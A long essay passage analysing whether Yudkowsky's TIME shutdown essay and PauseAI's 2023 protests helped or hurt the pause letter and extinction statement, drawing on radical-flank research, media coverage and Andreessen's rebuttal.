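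Osirak is an even worse precedent for the legal argument. Israel, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed a country that had, Iraq, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the raid. Yudkowsky added that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree about that, and some think the raid pushed Iraq into a larger, secret program.

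People who accused Yudkowsky of asking private individuals to hurt anyone were wrong, but he did propose that governments should, under certain conditions, bomb a country that had broken no promise. "Treaty enforcement" is too mild a description. "Lawful force" is doubtful too, because the United Nations Charter permits force between countries only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and Russia, Yudkowsky's own example of a holdout, could veto that approval.

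Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argued that most people use "violence" to mean force they can't predict or avoid, whereas they can learn what a law forbids and stay safe by obeying it. He also argued that private attacks wouldn't work, because a halt has to cover the whole world to save anyone, and if one company or researcher disappeared, others would buy the same chips and continue.

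Yudkowsky complained in the same piece that opponents had made up a quotation in which he called for "bombing datacenters". Although an airstrike is a kind of bombing, the phrase leaves out the treaty, the governments and the word "rogue", so it could also describe one person setting off a truck bomb. Yudkowsky added that TIME had given him one day to write the essay because the subject would soon stop being topical, but that he had thought he was wording this part carefully.

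By 2026 Yudkowsky had also softened one of his demands. In 2023 he had wanted to shut down every large cluster, but he now described a treaty that would gather the chips into a limited number of data centers and allow their use under international supervision. He still wanted the threat of airstrikes, this time using the example of North Korea, which he said was believed to have around fifty nuclear bombs.

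### PauseAI from May to Bletchley Park

Joep Meindertsma was a 31-year-old database engineer and the chief executive of Ontola, a small Dutch software firm. He had earlier co-founded Argu, a platform for online democracy, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He told Politico that a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had first made him worry about AI (Volpicelli, 2023, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he set up a Discord group and began recruiting people who shared his worry.

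Sources disagree about when this became PauseAI. PauseAI gives May 2023, but Volpicelli wrote on 24 May that the group had launched a month earlier, which would mean late April. Perhaps Meindertsma opened the Discord group in April and counts the founding from the first public activity in May. The difference doesn't matter for the flank effect, because the group came after both the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay on either date. The date could not be much earlier, since Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, published in Fortune, that the pause letter inspired the group's name.

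The Brussels protest was probably not PauseAI's first. The group's history starts with it, but PauseAI's dated list of protests starts earlier, and Volpicelli, writing the day after Brussels, also mentioned the protests in London and San Francisco. Brussels may have been the first protest held by Meindertsma's own Dutch circle, with volunteers elsewhere already using the name.

The list has fourteen entries for 2023 and marks two of them as not officially PauseAI's.

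| Date in 2023 | Place | Officially PauseAI? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 22 May | Google DeepMind, London | Yes |
| 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | Yes |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | Yes |
| 24 May | University College London | No |
| 3 June | United Nations building, New York | Yes |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | Yes |
| 16 June | Melbourne | Yes |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | Yes |
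| 13 July | London | Yes |
| 18 July | London | Yes |
| 11 August | Netherlands | Yes |
| 29 September | San Francisco | No |
| 21 October | Several countries | Yes |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park | Yes |

The protests were tiny. Volpicelli counted five people in Brussels, one with a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". The Discord group had about 140 members. For the first London protest, the organizers hoped to attract up to thirty people. They promised to stay on the public pavement and talk respectfully with DeepMind's employees, and said they might wear costumes. On the weekend between their two visits to DeepMind, they planned to recruit outside a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members had worried about AI for years.

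The small numbers did not discourage PauseAI. It advises in its guide for organizers that even a one-person protest can have a big impact if the press covers it. The Brussels protest supports this to some extent, since Politico and Euronews both covered a protest of five people. Meindertsma had also arranged to meet an official from a European commissioner's staff that day, though the meeting was postponed.

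In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI relied heavily on respectable names. The group said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether readers would board a plane if half of its engineers gave the same odds of a crash. It quoted warnings from Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn, named Hinton and Bengio as worried scientists, and cited the pause letter's 27,000 signatures, but did not mention Yudkowsky. The London organizers were less careful and quoted his essay alongside the pause letter in their announcement.

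The group also said in the release that companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. It added that no government wanted to pause first, so they had to agree on it together at a summit. Volpicelli also reported a demand for an AI treaty that all governments would sign.

Five months later, the British government was about to hold such a summit. The day before PauseAI's international protest of 21 October, Holly Elmore, who now leads the separate organization PauseAI US, announced it in *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023) as the largest AI safety protest so far. She listed seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague and Melbourne. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) objected that Matt Clifford, who was organizing the summit for the prime minister, had called a pause "premature" and did not expect "hard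 controls" from it. Meindertsma said he was glad that Britain was taking the lead but did not see enough urgency.

PauseAI then protested at the summit itself. It asked those invited to put safety ahead of economic growth, and asked lawmakers to work as if their lives depended on it. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, in the Islington Tribune, describes placards reading "Don't race if you don't know how to steer" and dozens of police on foot, bicycles and horseback around the park. Kabir Kumar, a protester, said he would like his eight-year-old sister to live to become an adult and did not think the world was on track for that, much as Yudkowsky had written about Nina.

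Participants in these protests pledged to follow PauseAI's code of conduct, which required them to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and cooperate with the police unless an instruction conflicted with their rights or safety. The code describes violence as the quickest way to undermine the group's message. Protesters also promise, under the heading "Action over doom", to focus on solutions so that the atmosphere stays hopeful enough for others to join.

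Meindertsma also argued for a pause in print, in a 2023 TIME article written with Otto Barten, the director of a Dutch foundation called the Existential Risk Observatory. They began with the extinction statement, noted that the United Nations secretary-general and the British prime minister had since taken up the concern, and used the statement as a reason to go further than its text did. At the end of June, WIRED published a long profile of PauseAI, *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction* (Meaker, 2023). A summary of the profile describes the idea of AI wiping out humanity as one that "sounds extreme" but is gaining ground.

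### Where each belongs on the grid

On the grid of agenda and tactics that Simpson and colleagues used, every row below except the last concerns agenda.

| | Pause letter | PauseAI in 2023 | Shutdown essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | At least six months | Until society is sufficiently prepared | Indefinite, perhaps decades |
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The same | All large training runs, under a falling ceiling |
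| Existing hardware | Keeps running | No demand to close it | Large clusters shut down |
| Who would act | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories refuse | Governments, through a summit and a treaty | Governments, including allied nuclear powers |
| Measures against countries that refuse | None named | None named at the first protests | Airstrikes, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Method | Open letter | Lawful protest, plus an article | Magazine essay |

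PauseAI took its name and threshold from the pause letter but asked for more. It thought a voluntary halt was unrealistic, and it set no end date for the pause. A pause that lasts until society is ready could last thirty years, so PauseAI was closer to Yudkowsky on duration than its name suggests. It differed from him mainly on enforcement and in sounding less certain, since a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is alarming but still means that catastrophe is unlikely.

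Reporters don't seem to have found the demands outlandish. Volpicelli called the protesters "doomsayers" and their demonstration "puny", but noted that their goals already had influential supporters, including Musk and members of the European Parliament. PauseAI's agenda was therefore slightly more radical than the pause letter's and much less radical than the essay's.

If tactics are the methods someone uses to press a demand, the essay's tactics were ordinary. Yudkowsky wrote an article for a magazine that also publishes politicians. The airstrikes belong to his agenda rather than his tactics, because he wanted governments to adopt them as policy and did nothing violent to bring that about. Similarly, a senator who argues for a war in a speech may have a radical agenda but is using an ordinary tactic.

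Readers may not classify it that way. Even Simpson and colleagues counted advocating violence against farmers as a tactic, though it is speech. The people advocating it were activists, while Yudkowsky wanted an alliance of governments to act, and a careful reader will notice the difference. But someone who has only heard the misquotation that he wants to bomb data centers will probably picture an extremist with a bomb, and so mistake a radical agenda for a radical tactic.

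The essay could therefore have had a larger flank effect, positive or negative, on people who knew only the misquotation than on people who had read the essay. Its place on the grid is clear from its text, but it is uncertain where its audience would have placed it.

PauseAI raises the opposite difficulty, because its method was mild by any general standard. In the experiments, the moderate groups held peaceful marches. PauseAI's protesters didn't block or break anything, and a European official who passes demonstrations every week would hardly consider a handful of people with placards radical.

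People who worked on AI safety had a different baseline for what was radical. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that they had traditionally worked from the inside, with laboratories, research centers and think tanks, and were cautious about campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. Even a protest with placards could look to them like a break with the approach that had earned them a hearing. One critic in the discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* accused the group of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that movement rests on. The critic wrote that blockading an AI company would only make protesters look like a "doomsayer caricature", much as an Extinction Rebellion protest would have looked in the mid-nineteenth century.

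The point about consensus also applies to peaceful protests such as PauseAI's in 2023, which did not blockade anyone. Passers-by who already believe in a danger may admire people who demonstrate against it. But protesters have to persuade those who have never heard of the danger that it exists, and five strangers are less convincing than Hinton. PauseAI seems to have understood this. Its statement of values says that people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so members must be "extra careful to not look crazy" and should mention how many of them have technical backgrounds.

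Haines judged radicals by how outside audiences see them, so the discomfort of AI safety researchers doesn't make PauseAI a radical flank unless officials, journalists or the public shared it. Most of the available evidence suggests they didn't, though it is weak. A commissioner's staff agreed to a meeting, and journalists wrote profiles with more curiosity than alarm. Outsiders who did find PauseAI extreme were probably reacting more to its claim that AI might end humanity than to its placards, and hundreds of respected signers made the same claim in the extinction statement on 30 May.

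In 2023, no one combined a demand like Yudkowsky's with methods that break the law. Two activists involved in PauseAI later pushed for civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she kicked them out, and in 2024 they founded their own group, Stop AI.

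## The argument that they made the two statements look moderate

Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, was grateful for David Brower, the combative first executive director of the Sierra Club, because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable". Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, two American researchers who study environmental campaigns, quote the remark in The Conversation. If Yudkowsky and PauseAI did the same favor for the pause letter and the extinction statement, four things must be true of at least one audience:

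1. It met the radical demand as well as one of the milder statements.
2. It noticed that these came from different people who wanted different things.
3. It judged the milder statement to be milder because of the comparison.
4. That judgment won the statement some support, signatures or a hearing.

Radicals can also help without any such comparison, by changing what people talk about or by giving a company a reason to settle with someone less demanding.

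### Meeting both demands

Anyone who read the shutdown essay also learned about the pause letter. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) summarizes the letter in its first sentence, and TIME linked to its news story about the letter a few lines later. Other journalists repeated the comparison to people who hadn't read the essay in TIME. Bhaimiya's *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, in Business Insider, reported that Yudkowsky thought the letter didn't go far enough and quoted the sentence about airstrikes. A reporter also raised the essay at a White House briefing. So some people encountered the two demands within minutes of each other, as participants did in the experiments with invented groups.

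On 30 May, however, Roose in the New York Times and Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, both explained the extinction statement by comparing it with the pause letter, and neither mentioned Yudkowsky or PauseAI. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the statement "yet another warning" and also went on to discuss the pause letter. If their readers found a single sentence without a deadline mild, the pause letter was probably the reason. The letter would then have been the radical flank, and the extinction statement would have gained just as much without the essay and the protests.

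### Telling them apart

Yudkowsky clearly separated himself from the letter's signers by announcing that he had refused to join them and explaining why. In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained if they disowned the radicals. Here the radical turned down the moderates' petition, which makes the difference at least as clear, and Bhaimiya based her whole story on it.

Some readers, however, grouped people by which AI risks worried them most rather than by how much they demanded. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute over the pause letter as a sign of an emerging, identity-based conflict between people most worried about AI's existing social effects and people most worried about future dangers. Someone firmly in the first camp had little reason to care whether someone in the second wanted a six-month pause or a permanent one.

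In his column on the extinction statement, Meyer noticed that it had dropped the "contentious pause business", but he thought it still shared a main fault of the pause letter, which was to draw attention to distant risks and away from propaganda and bias. He worried that it would feed a moral panic. Because he objected to the claim about extinction, he could not be satisfied by dropping the demand for a pause or by someone else demanding more.

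### Milder by comparison

A reader who knew both demands and did not confuse them might still have judged the pause letter as they would have without the essay. Simpson and colleagues' experiments give some support for this, because radical agendas had a weak effect in them.

Political scientists have found more support for this argument by asking about policies instead of groups. In six survey experiments on American politics, proposals far outside the mainstream made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and increased support for them. A six-month pause is a policy, so these results arguably fit the case better. But it was hardly a mainstream policy in March 2023, when most people were hearing of it for the first time. The essay may not make an idea look centrist if people don't yet have a view of what the centrist position is.

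The closest thing to a test of the essay itself was an informal one by a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for members of the effective altruism movement. Forum users were arguing about whether the essay would alienate people, and this user sent it to four friends, whom the user described as very smart and reasonable. None of the four belonged to the movement, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the user had discussed AI risk with only one of them.

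One friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts thought it possible. This friend concluded that developers should slow down drastically until they had the right safety measures. Another thought that something so powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was obviously dangerous and wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought and its argument incomplete. A later reply in the thread described the friends as open to the essay's ideas.

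Both reactions are close to what the signers of the pause letter wanted and far from airstrikes. This mildly supports the positive argument, since it suggests that people can dislike Yudkowsky's tone, ignore his remedy and still agree with the moderates. But it isn't evidence of contrast, because the user asked the friends about the essay, not the letter, and nobody gave the letter to four similar people to see whether they would reach the same view. The friends were also reading as a favor, which tends to make people more patient, although the user doubted that politeness much influenced what they said.

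### Who signed which statement

The pause letter gained thousands of signatures after the essay appeared, but the spreading news of the letter is enough to explain that growth. The well-known people who signed one text but not the other provide better evidence.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement at its release | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Signed | Thought the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause |
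| Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Thought a six-month pause would not help |
| Dario Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Avoided criticizing any company while he worked at Google |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign | |

Contrast with Yudkowsky's essay can't explain why the heads of the laboratories signed the sentence about pandemics and nuclear war but not the pause letter, because both texts were far milder than the essay. The difference in what the two texts asked for can explain it. Someone who believes in contrast could say that two months of hearing about Yudkowsky made the sentence respectable enough for a chief executive to sign. But the pause letter was still collecting signatures during those months. From 29 March on, it looked as mild next to the essay as it ever would, and the heads of the laboratories still didn't sign it.

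Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the laboratory heads, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. That is a little too cynical about Altman, who publicly supported some restrictions, though not the pause. Roose reports that by the time of the statement, Altman had spoken in favor of government licenses for the makers of the most advanced models. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues had also proposed an international body like the one that seeks to control the use of nuclear weapons.

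Hassabis explained both decisions to the journalist Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind. He rejected the pause because only the signers would stop and nobody could check that they had. He also argued that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so far more people would be able to build powerful systems once it ended.

Hassabis signed the extinction statement because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim, made by people like Yann LeCun, that there was no risk at all. He told Mallaby that nobody would have needed the statement if such people had not been saying there was nothing to see, and that it gave its signers a retort. In this account, the extreme position that made the statement worth signing was LeCun's, on the opposite side of the debate from Yudkowsky's. Hassabis was speaking well after the event, and people do not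 always know what made a position seem reasonable to them, but nothing he said suggests that Yudkowsky influenced him.

Dan Hendrycks told Roose something similar at the time. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said it was a misconception that there were just "a handful of doomers". If he was right, these leaders already agreed with the statement and needed to see that others did too. They also knew about Yudkowsky before he wrote for TIME. Bhaimiya quotes Altman's remark, possibly a jab, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes may have been new to Altman, but Altman must already have known that someone was much more alarmed than he was.

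Musk doesn't fit the contrast argument either, since he signed the more demanding text but not the milder one. Research on other industries offers little help. The pause letter was aimed at companies first, but Grandy and Hiatt point out that most of what scholars know about radical flanks comes from campaigns to influence elected officials, and that few studies examine campaigns aimed at companies.

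### A radical demand that changed the subject

The environmentalist Bill McKibben was one of the extinction statement's signers from outside technology. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. McKibben also led a campaign that Schifeling and Hoffman studied as a case of a radical flank effect.

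In 2012, McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in Rolling Stone. His group, 350.org, then organized students to press universities to sell their shares in the industry. Most climate activists had asked for economy-wide limits on carbon, without singling out an industry as the enemy. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* says only a handful of institutions pledged to divest, though Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, counted 749 by September 2017. Either way, Schifeling and Hoffman saw little effect on big fossil fuel companies' share prices and looked instead for an effect on the public debate.

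They collected about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers had published between 2011 and 2015, and used software to map how the people and ideas in them were connected. They tracked how often McKibben, 350.org and divestment came up, and then how the idea of divestment spread without McKibben's name attached. Finally, they used each idea's centrality in the map to measure how the rest of the debate changed. Roberts mentions that the software produced eigenvectors, which suggests a standard measure in which an idea scores highly if it is linked to other high-scoring ideas. A carbon tax would score higher if it came up alongside the main topics of the climate debate than if it came up only in articles about obscure tax proposals.

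Before the second half of 2012, liberal and conservative ideas were about equally central, and McKibben's were peripheral. Over the following months, his ideas and the liberal ones rose to become the most central on the map. Both dipped for about nine months from late 2014 but stayed above where they had started. The centrality scores of liberal ideas rose by 97 percent on average, and the score of a carbon tax rose by 134 percent.

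Schifeling and Hoffman think that translation into financial language accounted for much of the effect. Business publications such as The Economist and Bloomberg began discussing "stranded assets", meaning coal, oil and gas reserves that companies might never be able to sell, and the governor of the Bank of England took up the subject. By comparison, Naomi Klein's 2014 book against capitalism had a much smaller effect on the debate. They tentatively suggest that this was because no bank could restate her demand in terms of its own interests.

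This mechanism differs from contrast. Every participant in Simpson and colleagues' experiments read about the moderate group, so the radicals could change only the participants' opinion of it. McKibben seems to have changed how often newspaper readers came across a carbon tax. They could have read about it more often and liked it less, because centrality doesn't measure support.

The cause is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in October 2012, just as the liberal ideas began to rise, and severe weather was one of the topics that moved toward the center. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual because one of the two major parties denied the problem, and that the data ends before the 2016 election. The premise that the campaign had no financial effect is doubtful too. *Voice Through Divestment*, by Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo,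 found that divestment pledges that went viral depressed the share prices of all high-carbon companies. Financial newspapers may have written about stranded assets partly because investors were already losing money on them.

Like McKibben's campaign, Yudkowsky's essay contained an idea that officials could turn into ordinary regulation, a ceiling on computing power. But it also raised airstrikes on data centers, which were no easier to turn into regulation than the end of capitalism in Klein's book. McKibben's campaign also went on for years, whereas Yudkowsky had one essay, and most of PauseAI's early events drew a few dozen people.

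A similar study of AI would need articles from well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until at least 2024, counted by day. Schifeling and Hoffman could count by quarter, but GPT-4, the pause letter and the shutdown essay all appeared in the same quarter. Even daily counts could not separate the letter's effects from the essay's, so researchers would have to find newspapers that covered the letter but not the essay, perhaps in countries where TIME has few readers, and compare their coverage over the next months with that of other newspapers.

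The researchers would also need to distinguish PauseAI's demands from the pause letter's, which is hard for software because both use the word "pause". They could test for the kind of spread that Schifeling and Hoffman found by counting articles that discuss an indefinite halt or a limit on computing power without naming Yudkowsky. Someone would have to read a sample of these articles to see whether the writers took the ideas seriously or mocked them.

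### Insiders, outsiders and the pincer

In September 2023, Holly Elmore argued that people working on AI safety were using only half of the available methods. They played an "inside game" of joining companies, advising governments and doing research. She also wanted an "outside game" of protests and public pressure, which she argued would help the insiders.

Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement. The Humane League negotiates with food companies over the treatment of animals but also holds protests. Members of more radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. A company that knows this has a reason to make a deal with the Humane League. Elmore thought that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was in a weak position because companies could refuse it access.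 She wrote that under enough outside pressure, companies might be "begging" it to evaluate their work.

Elmore also made the contrast argument, saying that a demand for an indefinite pause would make the insiders' proposals seem more moderate. The bargaining argument does not depend on contrast, because a company can dislike the Humane League as much as ever and still sign an agreement to avoid something worse. But bargaining requires a credible threat, and in 2023 nobody had one. Five people outside Microsoft's offices could not harm the company. Bargaining therefore can't have helped the pause letter or the extinction statement that spring, though this is no objection to Elmore's plan, since she was writing mainly about what a larger movement could do.

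Others in the movement had told Elmore that protesters would reflect badly on everyone working on AI safety and make companies less cooperative. She conceded that this was possible but thought the risk was shrinking as more people formed their own opinions about AI. In her experience, radical vegans had made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to be heard. She was more worried that a pause would become a partisan issue. If Donald Trump called for one, she wrote, his opponents would turn against it overnight.

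Another participant in the same online debate objected that public pressure would lead the laboratories to work on looking good instead of doing what was safest. That is a serious problem for the bargaining argument, since a company under pressure will try to relieve it with as little effort as it can, and outsiders can see a press release more easily than they can judge a safety test. A sympathetic commenter agreed that radicals could have several good effects but guessed that People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, known for its confrontational campaigns, did more harm than good. The same commenter thought that AI protesters had an advantage because so few people had tried public advocacy that even the blandest kind would widen the range of acceptable opinion.

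A radical can make a strict licensing law look moderate, but that doesn't help the law if moderates never ask for it. Insiders in AI policy had often told one writer that they privately supported strong regulation, appreciated the people who were making it easier to discuss, and would support it publicly when the time was right. The writer came to think this was probably untrue, or at least exaggerated.

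A PauseAI volunteer later put the argument more briefly, writing that radicals and moderates form a "pincer movement" in which the radicals prime an audience for the moderates to persuade. The volunteer gave this as a reason to worry less about doing harm, not as the reason for protesting. The comment was a reply to *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who tries to get companies to adopt cheap safety measures. The essay describes a division of labor that makes this effect less likely. Moderates talk mostly to well-informed employees of AI companies, often in private, while radicals address politicians and the public. A voter who reads about a protest is therefore unlikely to hear a moderate's proposal for a safety test, and an engineer who does hear it knows enough to judge it without help from the protesters.

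## The argument that they made the whole warning look extreme

The argument for a negative radical flank effect assumes that a politician who has heard only from the radicals may think everyone worried about AI agrees with them. On this view, people took the shutdown essay, the PauseAI protests, the pause letter and the extinction statement for the work of one movement, known mainly for wanting to bomb data centers. That reputation made the movement's milder claims harder to believe, which either lost the letter and the statement some support or gave their opponents a better case against them.

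Any of these steps could have happened without the next. A reporter can confuse the letter with the essay without mentioning airstrikes, and a critic can bring up airstrikes repeatedly without persuading anyone who wasn't already hostile.

### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter made the news, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about AI. According to the official White House transcript, he began with the letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI and asking whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered directly that the letter raised challenges the administration had addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

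Doocy then quoted an unnamed expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she told him his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She again cited the comprehensive process and added that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns. When he asked whether President Biden was worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said they were taking this very seriously, and soon afterwards thanked him for the drama. The next reporter wanted to ask about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, and apologized for raising "a little more serious topic".

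*Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…* (Asher, 2023) and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* both put the briefing on Friday, which was 31 March. But in the transcript, Jean-Pierre referred to the letter as released "yesterday" and to the Trans Day of Visibility, which falls on 31 March, as "tomorrow".

The exchange can be read as ridicule. Both outlets put the laughter in their headlines, and Mediaite told the story as a comedy about a robot apocalypse. But it was also a first hearing at the White House for a claim that Yudkowsky had spent two decades making to small audiences. Within a day of the essay's publication, a spokeswoman for the president had to respond to it. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a later profile in Time, which had published the essay, mentions the briefing and adds that he went on to appear on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw,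 a Republican congressman from Texas. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user commenting under a copy of the essay compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts joke about a comet that is about to destroy the Earth, and hoped for a better ending.

The transcript partly supports the idea that people saw one movement. Doocy's second question was about the essay, but Jean-Pierre answered by talking about "the letter". Asher then reported that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", although the only institute he had mentioned so far was Yudkowsky's. A reader could easily conclude that Yudkowsky's colleagues had written the pause letter, until Asher introduced the Future of Life Institute several paragraphs later.

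There is no sign, however, that the confusion harmed the letter that afternoon. Jean-Pierre said much the same about the letter before and after the laughter, though this is weak evidence of what officials believed, since press secretaries repeat prepared lines whatever they think of the question. No one mentioned airstrikes. People laughed at the prediction that everyone would die and at Doocy's deadpan delivery. Two months later, the signers of the extinction statement made a milder version of that prediction.

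### Headlines about bombs

Other journalists did write about the airstrikes. Data Center Dynamics, which is read by people who run data centers, took its headline from the essay's most alarming line, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, though the story began with Yudkowsky's proposals to cap computing power and track chip sales. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opens with the sentence "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* skipped the airstrikes and led with the nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky had ranked nuclear war against extinction, not against advanced AI, but he expected advanced AI to cause extinction, so the headline is less unfair than it looks.

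Mike Solana, who writes the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, went further in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, where he described his subject as "the AI doomer suggestion we start bombing data centers". This wording is close to the misquotation Yudkowsky complained about in 2026, and it attributed one man's proposal to AI doomers as a group.

These examples show that the label existed, but not how common it was, because a search for headlines about bombing will find them even if they are rare. The stories were sometimes more careful than their headlines. Futurism described Yudkowsky as wanting to end AI "militantly", but also reported that he had refused to sign the pause letter, and why, so anyone who read that far learned that there were two positions. The writer ended by suggesting that his view might be worth a listen.

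### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the early web company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on his firm's website on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) reported on the essay the same day. Andreessen never names Yudkowsky in the essay, but he uses Yudkowsky's demands at least three times.

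Andreessen divides the people who want to restrict AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms that economists borrowed from the American prohibition of alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from it. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarizes the AI Baptists as missionaries of a moral panic and the AI Bootleggers as those who take advantage of the hysteria. Andreessen's Baptists include people who believe that AI will kill everyone, some of them "actual innovators" of the technology. He says they argue for restrictions ranging from a ban on development "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". Yudkowsky's position was at the far end of that range, but Andreessen does not mention how few people shared it.

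Andreessen then uses the airstrikes to justify attacking people's characters. He says he would not normally question his opponents' motives, but will do so because their position is so unscientific and extreme and is "already calling for physical violence". He suggests that developers who say they are afraid are really boasting about how important their work is. He says safety researchers are paid to be doomers, that "AI risk" has become a cult, and that cults can find it hard to avoid violence. The charge of boasting fits laboratory leaders who had signed the extinction statement, but not Yudkowsky, who has never run a company that builds such systems. In a clear case of assimilation, people who had asked only for the risk to be a priority had their motives questioned partly because of a demand they had never made.

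Andreessen copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a dramatic event will soon transform the world, and adds his own examples in brackets, including "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had rejected that reading of his essay more than two months earlier.

Without Yudkowsky's essay, Andreessen would lose his stated excuse for questioning motives, but most of his case would remain. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, that it wants nothing, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He considers the extinction claim untestable, and believes that large companies will use regulation to shut out competitors, as he says the big banks did after 2008. He also fears that China will win if America slows down. He is almost as harsh toward people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, although none of them had proposed bombing data centers,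 and he warns readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI.

Andreessen's reason for writing also complicates the negative argument. Shin (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and demands for regulation had come to a point where he couldn't let them continue. He was complaining that officials were listening to the warnings, and he would have had less reason to write seven thousand words against them if they had lost their credibility by June.

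Andreessen also had a financial reason to oppose regulation. His firm invests in AI companies, and he ends the essay by saying it is thrilled to back the people who build them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host, Ben Thompson, says he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to "talk one's book", or promote what they have money in, though he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI. A critic writing for Disconnect noted that the firm had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and needed a new story after that market collapsed. This doesn't make Andreessen's arguments wrong, but it makes it likely that he would have opposed AI regulation whatever TIME had published in March.

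### The worries of people who agreed

People who shared the concern about AI were often the most embarrassed by how others expressed it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Perkins wrote that fearmongering on this scale looks "absolutely insane" to anyone who does not already consider doom likely. Worse, in Perkins's view, Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes" over a threat that nobody could prove. If a participant in the movement's own forum believed the essay called for nuclear strikes, a busy congressional aide could not be expected to know that it didn't. The four friends who read the essay itself reacted more mildly, which fits the suspicion that the summary did more damage than the text. Perkins also pointed out that most AI researchers didn't share Yudkowsky's views, so at least this reader could dislike Yudkowsky without confusing his views with everyone else's.

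Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, provides the closest thing to testimony from a laboratory's policy staff. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) introduces Clark's essay on OpenAI's 2019 decision not to release the whole of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Clark compares such warnings to a bet on the stock market, where someone can be right about the future and still get the timing wrong. In a longer extract, posted as *GPT2, Five Years On*, he complains that in AI policy, people who think they are fighting for the survival of humanity don't want to compromise, and so fail to notice how unpopular and unreasonable their ideas sound to others. He warns them about "the costs of counterreaction", saying that in trying to raise an army to save the future, they may create and equip another that fights for its rights in the present.

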